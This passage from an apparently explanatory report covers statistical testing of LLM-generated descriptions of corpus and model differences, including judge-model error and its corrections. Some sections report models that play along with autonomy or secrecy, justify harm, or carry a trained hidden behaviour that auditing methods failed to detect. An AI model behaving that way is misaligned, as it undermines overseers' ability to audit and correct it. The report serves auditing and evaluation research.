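Fresh texts remove the bias from selection but not the luck of the draw. If the medical group repeated its study with 1,000 new answers of each kind, V would usually land within a few points of 0.21. Its standard error is

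√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59/1,000) ≈ 0.022

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.25. With 100 answers of each kind and the same prevalences, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.35. With 20 of each it would run from −0.09 to 0.51, which includes no difference at all and a difference in the opposite direction.

A significance test summarizes this as a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if the corpora did not really differ. With 20 answers of each kind, the p-value is about 0.09. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so they accept that a description of a nonexistent difference will pass one time in twenty.

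A one-in-twenty chance of accepting a false description is tolerable when testing a single description, but not when testing a list. If researchers test 60 false descriptions at the 0.05 level, three will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 95%. There are two standard ways to correct for this.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 60 candidates, the threshold becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%. Movva and colleagues used it for their lists of 20, with a threshold of 0.0025. The correction is strict, so it also rejects true but modest differences.

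The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* allows some false discoveries but limits their share. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th smallest with a limit of q × i/M, where M is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. It then accepts every candidate up to the last one that meets its limit. The limit rises with each position in the list. With 60 candidates and q = 0.05, it is about 0.0008 for the smallest p-value and 0.01 for the twelfth smallest.

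In 2023 Zhong and colleagues used this procedure with q = 0.10. Their system had produced 3,296 discoveries, but paying people to check just 21 of them cost about $1,500. Thirteen passed, and about one of those is probably false. The researchers had picked the 21 by hand, partly because they looked likely to reach significance, so the pass rate among the rest could well be lower.

### A test on real changes to models

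Pope and colleagues combined these safeguards to look for side effects of changes to a model. After their proposer writes a hypothesis for a group of related prompts, a second language model, the judge, is given the hypothesis and one held-out response at a time. The judge isn't told which model wrote the response. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the hypothesis's description of the original model. Half of the responses come from the original model and half from the changed one.

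They compare the two sets of scores with a *Mann–Whitney test*, which uses only their order. The test pairs every response from one model with every response from the other and calculates the AUC, the share of pairs in which the original model's response has the higher score. In effect, it checks whether the AUC is further above 0.5 than chance would explain. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.05 across all hypotheses from the same set of prompts. For hypotheses that pass, they also calculate the AUC on the other groups of prompts to see whether the difference is local.

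They studied three changes. *Reasoning distillation* trained Llama 3.1 8B on step-by-step solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. *Knowledge editing* altered the weights of Llama 3 8B to change ten facts. *Unlearning* trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from Persona, which has statements that a model can agree or disagree with; BOLD, which has openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete; and TruthfulQA. The figures are averages over three runs.

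| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Passed | AUC, same group of prompts | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
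| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Distillation changed the model most, as expected from such broad training. The distilled model kept to the task and reasoned step by step. Less predictably, it also described itself as an AI without personal goals and favoured human supervision, while the original model sometimes played along with ideas of autonomy or secrecy.

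Knowledge editing should have changed ten facts and little else. A standard test that compares how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No" to the Persona statements showed almost no change. But in its longer responses, the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and on BOLD prompts it often described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so a plausible explanation is that this edit also affected unrelated responses.

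The model that had unlearned Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and got more facts wrong on BOLD prompts. The strongest of these differences had an AUC of only 0.644, and the average was 0.59, slightly below the 0.605 in the medical example.

The zero for unlearning on Persona is good evidence that the judge doesn't find differences everywhere. It is weaker evidence that there were none. Pope and colleagues give a formula for the smallest AUC that can reach significance with N judgments:

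0.5 + z/√(3N)

where z depends on how strict the threshold is. For the first discovery among 135 hypotheses, z is about 3.4. The unlearning tests used 400 judgments per hypothesis, so the AUC had to reach about 0.60. A set of differences as weak as those on BOLD could have gone undetected on Persona.

The distillation tests used only 120 judgments per hypothesis, so by the same formula the strict threshold requires an AUC of 0.68. Yet hypotheses with an AUC of 0.593 passed. Because 108 of the 135 hypotheses were accepted, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the last of them rose to 108/135 × 0.05 = 0.04, and at that level an AUC of 0.593 is just enough. Whether a modest difference passes therefore depends partly on how many other differences are on the list.

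The Mann–Whitney test assumes that judgments are independent, but on TruthfulQA many of them concern responses to the same question. The 817 questions are split into 15 groups, with about 54 per group on average, so 400 judgments must include repeats of the same questions. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 400, and the p-values for TruthfulQA are probably too low.

The other concern is the wording of the hypotheses, which tend to be long in this system because every extra clue helps the judge tell the models apart. In one hypothesis that passed, one model "presents subjects as entertainers" and makes mostly minor factual errors, while the other turns them into political figures tied to the USSR or Albania. If the judge relied only on mentions of Albania, the whole hypothesis would pass, including the part about minor errors. Pope and colleagues say that a validated hypothesis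 need not be accurate in every clause. They also use a language model to condense the validated hypotheses into short themes, such as the edited model's greater willingness to justify harm. These themes are the easiest part to read, but no statistical test covers them.

### Testing thousands of features at once

Methods that start from features rather than sentences can test every feature in the dictionary, which makes the problem of multiple tests much worse. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of an experiment with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ between the groups. Even if a test at the 5% level finds all 100, it will also accept 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. About 83% of the 595 discoveries would be false.

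The usual corrections for multiple testing fit this setting badly. Bonferroni is very strict when there are thousands of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or depend on each other in particular ways. Features of language overlap in complicated ways, so this condition may not be met. For example, a text that activates a feature for "inflation" will probably activate one for "prices" too.

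Carlson's solution limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, for a small k that the researcher chooses in advance. The method sets its threshold by simulating results that could arise by chance. It multiplies each text's deviation from the average by a random number, recalculates the result for every feature, and records the k-th largest. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the value that the k-th largest result exceeds only 5% of the time. All features of a text share the same random number, so features that occur together in the data also vary together in the simulation. Carlson proved that this works for large samples even when features far outnumber texts, provided that k stays small.

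Carlson applied the method to people's written answers from published economics experiments. The table compares results at 95% confidence for k = 1, which allows no false discoveries, and k = 5, which allows up to four.

| What one group had done | Texts | Features tested | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an expert's explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
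| Read a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Learned that someone had read an article before joining a campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

The extra discoveries can come with a larger share of false ones when the list is short. Four false discoveries would be 2.5% of a list of 162, but 24% of a list of 17. Carlson also shows how to limit the share of false discoveries instead of their number, which may suit a short list better.

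A *placebo test* checks a procedure's error control without relying on theory. The researcher assigns the labels at random and runs the same analysis, so any discovery must be false. In the medical example, the group could toss a coin for each question to decide which answer to label "expert". If the procedure still found many differences, its error control would have failed. Carlson uses placebo tests to find how large k can safely be.

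These guarantees apply to the features, not to their names, so Carlson checks each name separately. A language model uses the name to predict which held-out texts the feature is active in, and Carlson reports the accuracy with a confidence interval. The discoveries shown as well described have an accuracy above 0.75. This is a low bar for rare features, because if a feature is active in 5% of texts, a name that fits no text is still right 95% of the time. Precision and recall would reveal such a name, but Carlson defines them without reporting them for these experiments.

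### Significant differences and large ones

A p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it. In the medical example, the difference between 620 of 1,000 expert answers (62.0%) and 609 of 1,000 model answers (60.9%) would be far from significant. With the same percentages and 100,000 answers of each kind, the p-value would be below one in a million. The difference would still be 1.1 percentage points, too small for a reader to notice after seeing a hundred answers of each kind.

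Ranking discoveries by p-value can be misleading because a smaller p-value doesn't always mean a bigger difference. In the 2023 results of Zhong and colleagues, women's accounts of happy moments "mention children or family" more often, with a validity of 0.08 and a p-value of 0.00001. The complaint about legroom has twice the validity, 0.16, but a larger p-value, 0.001.

A test can also miss a real difference, so not finding one doesn't show that it is absent. By Pope and colleagues' formula, detecting an AUC of 0.605 with 80% probability takes about 190 judgments if it is the only hypothesis tested. If it has to be the first discovery among 135 hypotheses, it takes about 540 judgments, more than they used for any of the three changes.

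Stating both prevalences and an interval for their difference avoids most of this confusion, as in "62% against 41%, a difference of 17 to 25 points". How large a difference must be to matter depends on its consequences. Harmful advice in reply to 3.4% of prompts could be reason enough not to release a model, while a 13-point rise in the use of tables probably wouldn't be.

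## Can the model that applies the description be trusted?

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which texts were sampled, but not for the judge model's mistakes. If the model makes more mistakes on one corpus than on the other, the results can show a difference that doesn't exist, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around that false difference.

### How a judge can create a difference

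In the medical example, suppose 30% of the expert answers and 30% of the model's answers give an example. The judge correctly answers yes for 90% of these in both groups. It also wrongly answers yes for 15% of the expert answers without an example, but for only 5% of the model answers without one.

| | Expert answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that give an example | 300 | 300 |
| The judge says yes to | 270 | 270 |
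| Answers that don't | 700 | 700 |
| The judge says yes to | 105 | 35 |
| Reported total | 375 (37.5%) | 305 (30.5%) |

The false gap of 7 points has a p-value of about 0.001, even though the judge gets about 90% of the 2,000 answers right, which most people would find reassuring.

In general,

reported prevalence = p × r + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true prevalence, r is the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of true cases it catches) and f is its *false-positive rate*. If r and f are the same for both corpora, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f. This number, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. A judge with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on both sides would shrink the 21-point gap in statements of certainty to about 17 points, but it couldn't create a gap from nothing.

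A judge's error rate can differ between groups of texts when the judge reacts to the whole text instead of the predicate. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this *halo effect*, using a review that praises an airline's staff and calls the flight enjoyable. The review doesn't mention breakfast, but a hurried reader might agree that it says the breakfast is good. If one airline's passengers are happier overall, such readers will mistakenly find more praise for breakfast in its reviews. Zhong and colleagues also worried that workers who associate women with family might find family more readily in women's accounts of happy moments. Hiding the source of each text helps only if readers can't infer it from the text.

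A system that keeps the best of 60 candidates will favour those whose scores the judge's mistakes inflate. Testing on held-out texts reduces the effect of luck but does not remove this inflation, because the judge repeats its mistakes on those texts too.

### How well judges agree with people

For the 13 discoveries that crowdworkers confirmed for Zhong and colleagues, the average validity was 0.29 according to the system's own judge and 0.12 according to the crowdworkers' answers. The judge's score was higher in all 13 cases. The gap was large for "uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling" (0.45 against 0.09) and small for "discusses coronavirus-related topics" (0.27 against 0.21). The two sets of scores ranked the discoveries similarly, with a correlation of 0.71, so the judge's scores were more reliable for ranking descriptions than for measuring their validity.

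Some of the excess comes from sources other than the judge's errors. Selection may account for a little of it, as with the complaint about legroom. The crowdworkers also used a scale on which "Likely Yes" counts as 0.75 and "Likely No" as 0.25, so workers who always chose these cautious answers would halve the measured gap even if they were right about every text.

The choice of people to compare the model against also matters. Zhong and colleagues rated the relevance of 400 candidate descriptions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with GPT-4's but only 0.10 with crowdworkers'. For the medical answers, a good model may be a better standard than a crowdworker but a worse one than a doctor.

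Agreement figures also depend on the task. Truetsch and colleagues labelled over 1,000 hypotheses by hand and found that their judge gave the same score in 80.3% of cases. The possible scores were 0, ½ and 1, and the average error was 0.104, so nearly all the disagreements were by half a point. But this judge compared a proposed description with the correct one, so the figure doesn't show how well a model can tell whether a single image or text satisfies a predicate, or whether the model errs equally on both sets.

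High agreement can even hide a failure to do the job. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests of grammar that pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, no more than half of them chose the sentence that the test's makers had marked as acceptable. Tang and Qu then asked three language models to choose:

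- The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for panels of five people.
- They caught only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs, while a single person caught 47%.

A judge that always sided with the test's makers would agree with people on about 95% of pairs and catch no flaws. The English figures are rough because only 19 pairs were flawed. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models came closer to people, catching 38% to 46% of the flaws, while one person caught 50%.

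The same problem affects rare predicates, such as the question about pregnancy. Measuring a judge's sensitivity on such a predicate requires enough cases where it is true.

Tang and Qu also found that one of their filters, based on Gemini, wrongly rejected some pairs that most people supported. Ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these pairs than on those the filter accepted. The filter was therefore removing sentences that are difficult for language models but not for people. A model that judges other models' answers could make the same mistakes they do, as Dunlap and colleagues suspected of their proposer.

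### How often the judge changes the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors matter for claims comparing two groups of texts. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science and formed 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels, then again with labels from 18 language models, each given several prompts.

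Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and those from the smallest in about 50%. Random labels would have done so in 53%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels, for example, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Even when they got the direction right, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

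Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false discovery, although the two results barely differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained substantial far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and more capable ones did better, so current models probably make fewer errors. The gains from size were slowing, though. Moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to the 70-billion one reduced the error rate only from 37% to 32%.

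Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. We would expect this if the few mistakes fell mostly on one side of the comparison. The rate of wrong conclusions also had no significant correlation with how well human annotators agreed, so a task that people find clear isn't necessarily safe to give to a model.

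Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. It can be accidental, but it is also easy to do on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A reader who sees results from one model and prompt can't tell whether the researchers tried others, so Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

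### One model in every role

Many systems could use the same model to propose descriptions, judge them and summarise the results. Suppose this model counts any phrase with "such as" as giving an example. It proposes "gives an example" because experts often write "such as", confirms the description by the same loose standard, and then reports that experts illustrate their advice with examples. The three steps agree, so the output doesn't reveal the error.

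Zhong and colleagues trained the model Flan-T5 on its own judgments. For each problem, they gave it two groups of four texts, had it write eight descriptions and score them, and trained it to produce the highest-scoring one. After 30,000 problems, the average validity of its descriptions had risen from 0.22 to 0.37 by its own scoring and from 0.07 to 0.10 by crowdworkers' scoring.

The improvement was real, but the model's own score overstated it fivefold. Most of the discrepancy existed before training, when the model's score was already three times the human one. Training raised the ratio to nearly four. A researcher with only the model's scores would not have noticed the original exaggeration or the increase.

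Different models often make the same mistakes, so using a different model as the judge is only a partial safeguard. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models from different companies with Jev, a different kind of judge, which returns only probabilities and no explanation. Each judge applied the same written criteria to texts that people had already rated. The researchers examined Jev's 12 most confident errors on graded criteria from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For a second judge of Jev's kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

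Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, because most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the human raters had disagreed, which made the official label doubtful. Even so, a second model's agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Pooling the judges' votes didn't help much either, since Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

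### When careful readers disagree

Sometimes there is no correct answer about whether a description applies to a text, so two competent judges could disagree. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the predicate "mentions people" and the text "I woke up this morning." The speaker is a person, but "people" is plural and usually means others.

Such disagreements can change whether a reader finds a difference at all, as well as the counts. Given the description "gives an example", a lenient reader accepts "painkillers such as ibuprofen", while a strict one wants an illustration, such as a description of how a typical patient recovers. If experts name more drugs but describe no more patients, only the lenient reader will find a difference, even though both counted correctly by their own standards.

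Zhong and colleagues let their crowdworkers answer "Confusing/Cannot be decided" and counted each such answer as two scores of 0.5 in the average. If two workers are certain that a predicate holds and a third finds it confusing, the text scores 0.75 instead of 1. Ambiguity therefore pulls scores towards the middle and usually makes a difference look smaller. This is cautious, but a small measured difference can then result from either a weak difference or an unclear description.

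A better solution is to rewrite the predicate. Zhong and colleagues suggest having a language model make it more specific, for example by changing "mentions people" to "mentions one or more humans". The new wording is a new hypothesis, so it needs another test, preferably on texts that weren't used in the rewriting.

Written criteria can also omit conventions that human raters take for granted. In one dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used, people rated essays by learners of English on a five-point scale, and 36% of their ratings were in the top two levels. Jev and the three language models put at most 4% there. The human raters may have graded the essays by the standard expected of learners, but the same pattern would appear if the four automated judges rarely gave top marks to any text. If a judge is equally strict with both corpora, a comparison between them may still hold, but a claim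 such as "62% of expert answers do this" won't.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample from each corpus. The group in the medical example could ask doctors to label 200 expert answers and 200 model answers. If the true prevalence is 30% in both corpora, the group could use these labels alone to estimate the gap to within about 9 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It could also use them to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the judge's verdicts on the other 800 answers in each corpus.

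The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from medical screening, solves the earlier equation for the true prevalence:

p = (reported prevalence − f) / (r − f)

For the experts this gives (0.375 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.30, and for the model (0.305 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30, so the false difference disappears. In practice r and f are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected prevalence:

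[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

R is the reported prevalence and n is the number of texts that the judge alone labelled. Among the texts that people labelled, m₁ satisfy the predicate and m₀ don't. More machine judgments shrink only the first term, so beyond some point only more human labels help. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so a poor judge makes the interval much wider. With the same numerator, a judge with a J of 0.1 gives an interval eight times as wide as a judge with a J of 0.8.

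In the medical example, the corrected gap would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points, slightly wider than the 9 points from the human labels alone. The correction removes the judge's bias, but at this sample size the judge adds no precision.

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. In its simplest form, it measures how far the judge is off on the labelled sample and subtracts that from the judge's figure for the rest. Among the 200 labelled expert answers, people would typically find 60 that give an example and the judge 75, an excess of 7.5 points. Subtracting this from 37.5% gives 30%. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight:

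estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other texts − judge's average on the labelled texts)

Researchers choose λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human average. In the medical example, λ would be about 0.54 for the experts and 0.67 for the model, and the margin would shrink to about 6.4 points. Having people label about 390 answers of each kind would give the same margin.

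These methods need different assumptions. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled texts differ from the rest, for instance if they come from different doctors. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, but only if r and f stay the same. One measurement of the judge's error rates can therefore be reused for another corpus only if the rates are the same there.

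That shortcut is risky when comparing corpora. In the medical example, pooling the two false-positive rates into an average of 10% would increase the false gap from 7 points to nearly 9. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real data. Mistral Large judged whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly, and its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's.

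| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ got the direction right, and it made the lead three times too large. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the two sources before sharing error rates, and warns that passing this check isn't enough. With 200 labels per corpus, the medical judge would probably pass, because the interval for the difference in J would run from about −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero. Two corpora can also have the same J but different error rates. If a judge had r = 0.95 and f = 0.15 for experts but r = 0.85 and f = 0.05 for the model, J would be 0.8 for both, and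 its results would still show a false gap of 10 points. Comparing r and f separately would reveal the difference, given enough labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections on their social science tasks. Both reduced false discoveries, one of them to about the intended 5%, but the share of real differences they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with an uncorrected mix of human and machine labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. The less reliable the judge, the less its verdicts can add to the human labels. This may explain why PPI++ helped in the medical example, where the judge has a J of 0.75 for one corpus and 0.85 for the other. A group can't know whether its judge is reliable enough to help until people have labelled some texts from both corpora.

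## How do the systems perform when the true difference is known?

A held-out test can confirm a description but can't show whether the system missed a better one. To check for this, researchers use corpora whose difference they already know, often because they created it, and compare the system's description with the known difference. They can also remove the difference, in which case the system should report that there is none.

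Even when the true difference is known, someone has to decide whether a system's answer means the same thing. If the right answer is "states how certain the advice is", a grader might accept "hedges more", call it related, or reject it. Choices like this can double a system's success rate.

### Datasets that people had already described

Zhong and colleagues (2022) tested their system on 54 pairs of corpora from existing classification datasets. In one pair, for example, the texts on one side were labelled "sports". The correct answers were descriptions that people had written of each labelled class, 2.2 per class on average. The system gave five descriptions for each pair. The researchers rated these without knowing which version of the system had produced them, and counted the best of the five.

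| Version of the system | Mostly the same meaning | Close | Correlated, but a different meaning | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large GPT-3, trained for the task, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Smaller GPT-3, trained for the task, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Smaller GPT-3, untrained, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Smaller GPT-3, untrained, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |

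The paper's summary gives a success rate of 76% for the large model, 61% for the smaller trained one and 7% for the version with neither training nor a verifier. These figures count "close" answers as successes, such as "is about sports team" when the correct answer is "is about sports". The best system's description had mostly the same meaning as the human one for 31 of the 54 pairs (57%).

The large model also needed several guesses to reach that result. Its top-ranked description had mostly the right meaning for only 13 pairs, compared with 14 for the smaller trained model. With five guesses, the large model succeeded on 31 pairs and the smaller one on 22. The large model was apparently better at producing good descriptions, but the verifier often failed to rank them first. Even when Zhong and colleagues gave the verifier the human descriptions, its accuracy at telling the two classes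 apart was well below 100%.

Researchers rated 1,350 descriptions by hand because BERTScore, a standard automatic measure of how similar two texts are, barely distinguished the systems. It gave the best system 0.930 and the worst 0.899.

For two of the six pairs where the best system produced only unrelated descriptions, the system's description was more accurate than the human one. Both pairs came from SUBJ, the dataset of film reviews and plot summaries. The human description was "contains subjective opinions" and the system's was "is a review of a movie". The other four were real failures. For example, the system's best attempt at describing questions that ask about an entity was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

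Even a careful reader may not write the best available description. In a separate test, one of the researchers read 20 sentences from each of ten clusters of Wikipedia text, wrote a description of each cluster, and then picked the best of the system's five descriptions for each. Based on crowdworkers' judgments, the researcher's descriptions had an average classification accuracy of 0.77, and the system's had 0.80. The difference is small, and the system's score benefited from the researcher's choice among its descriptions.

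### A planted difference beside a more obvious one

Some of those public datasets may have been in GPT-3's training data. For their 2023 benchmark, SynD5, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude write new texts, each with a chosen topic, genre and language. They built 300 problems from these texts. In each problem, the corpora differ completely in one respect the user doesn't care about, and partly or completely in another the user does care about.

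For example, suppose one corpus is entirely in English, with 80% of its texts about sports, and the other is entirely in French, with 80% of its texts about art. If the user asks how the topics differ, "is in English" is the wrong answer, even though it is true and has the highest possible validity.

The system had to give a single description. With GPT-4 as the proposer, it was right this often:

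| How the system chose its answer | User's goal in the prompt | No goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validity, according to a checking model | 27% | 15% |
| At random from the candidates | 8% | 5% |

Claude graded the answers. The examples in its instructions treat "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as related but not the same. If related answers also count, the best version's score rises from 27% to 53%. But the worst version's score rises from 5% to 24%, so the looser standard also gives more credit to a system that isn't told what the user wants and doesn't check its answers.

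Each corpus contained only ten texts, so the proposer having read too little can't be the main cause of the low scores. A more likely cause is how the system chose its answer. The checking model estimated validity without considering the goal, and the distracting difference separated the corpora perfectly. If a candidate named the language, the system would probably choose it. The goal could therefore help only by keeping such candidates off the list.

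A stronger proposer did not fix this. GPT-3.5 also scored 27% with the goal and the checking model. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with *New York Times* articles that differed in topic and location, GPT-3.5 scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 55%. The texts and the wording of the right answers therefore affected the score more than the choice between these two models. Current models would probably do better, but the same problem would remain if the system still picked the candidate with the highest validity.

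### Models told to play a role

Pope and colleagues planted differences in a model's behaviour. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as "interested in acquiring power" or "a believer in Hinduism". They chose 36 traits that show up readily in writing.

They then gave both versions statements related to the other 35 traits and asked whether each was something the model would say. One statement was that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary version agreed and added that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The version with the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas and dharma. The proposer wrote that this version "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens", which names the planted trait.

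Using statements about other traits made the test harder and more realistic, because someone auditing a model doesn't know which subject to ask about. When the statements were about the planted trait itself, the system named it more than 99% of the time.

Pope and colleagues ran the experiment four times for each trait. Each run produced 35 descriptions, one for each group of statements, and nearly all passed the statistical test. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether each description named the planted trait, and on average 65% did.

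The paper also reports that the system recovered the trait in every run, but a run counted as a success if Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least one of its 35 descriptions as naming the trait. If Gemini wrongly accepted just 5% of descriptions that missed the trait, and its errors were independent, a run with no correct descriptions would still count as a success 83% of the time. Some such errors are likely, since two of the researchers checked 60 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with 83% and 77% of them. The two researchers agreed with each other on 77%.

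The success rate also varied widely between traits. The system named a desire to influence the world in 88% of cases, but opposition to immigration in 38% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. Pope and colleagues suggest that Gemini was reluctant to express those last two views even when instructed to, in which case better prompts would not help much. Atheism (48%) and support for gun rights (46%) seem to be different, because Gemini did express those views, but only when a statement touched on a related subject.

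Some groups of statements helped the system much more than others. It found 95% of the other planted traits from statements about wanting a large following, but only 41% from statements about being politically conservative.

Descriptions that missed the trait had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. A judge could therefore tell the two versions apart almost as well with a description that missed the trait as with a correct one. On statements from other groups, the averages were 0.82 and 0.92, respectively.

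Pope and colleagues found that these descriptions typically captured something related to the true difference but less specific. A plausible example is "Model 1 presents itself as a neutral AI, while Model 2 speaks as a person with opinions", which would be true for nearly all 36 traits and so would not identify any of them. A high AUC shows that a description helps a judge recognise the models, but not that it identifies what changed.

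A higher threshold wouldn't solve this. For the three real changes that Pope and colleagues studied, the descriptions that passed had average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74, so the misses in this experiment scored higher than most confirmed descriptions of real changes. The gap also suggests that planted personas are much easier to detect than the side effects of ordinary training, so the 65% may be optimistic for detecting those side effects.

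### Models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Training can change a model's behaviour more subtly than instructions in a prompt usually do. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests two methods on models that other researchers had trained to behave in a particular way. One method groups a language model's notes on each pair of responses, and the other compares how often a sparse autoencoder's features are active. Both used 1,000 prompts that came from real conversations and were not selected to bring out the trained behaviour.

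Both methods detected the Qwen model's training on risky financial advice, and the note-taking method described it plainly. A reader could easily mistake one of the autoencoder method's descriptions for a finding about grammar, because it described the retrained model as using more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions.

Only the note-taking method reported that the retrained model's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. Nobody had planted this difference deliberately, so a benchmark with only the risky advice as a correct answer would have counted the finding as a mistake, even though the difference was real and large.

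Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Instead, they reported real side effects of the training. Both reported that the model's responses were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive or unfinished. The note-taking method also reported that the model made up facts more often. That claim applied to 26.5% of the held-out prompts and was right for 72.0% of those.

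The researchers then checked the responses and found that the model had never stated the assumption. Few of the prompts gave it any reason to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent, so the texts contained almost nothing for the methods to describe. Someone auditing the model would still be misled as much as if the methods had overlooked a visible pattern, because they would see a list of true, fairly harmless differences and no sign of the one that mattered. Prompts chosen to make the user's gender relevant might have helped, and the researchers think that access to the model's internal activity could have revealed the assumption.

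Researchers can sometimes establish the true difference without planting one, as they did by searching for tables in responses from the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A similar search found equations in 5.2% of the older version's responses and 11.1% of the newer one's. Only the autoencoder method had reported this difference explicitly. The note-taking method had indicated only that the older version lacked advanced formatting. This kind of check takes little effort, but it works only for properties that a program can recognise.

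### When there is nothing to find

Some systems can't report "no difference". The 2022 system prompted GPT-3 to complete a sentence that presupposed a difference, and it always returned five descriptions. HypotheSAEs, by Movva and colleagues, returns as many hypotheses as the user requests. A useful control for such systems is to withhold the information they need and measure how well they still score.

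To test whether their smaller trained model was only repeating its training data, Zhong and colleagues replaced the proposer with a "memorising" one, a fixed list of the descriptions they had written to train it. Only the verifier used the texts, to choose five descriptions from the list. At least one of the five matched the human description or was close to it for 10 of the 54 pairs. The smaller trained model did this for 33 pairs, so it was doing more than repeating its training data.

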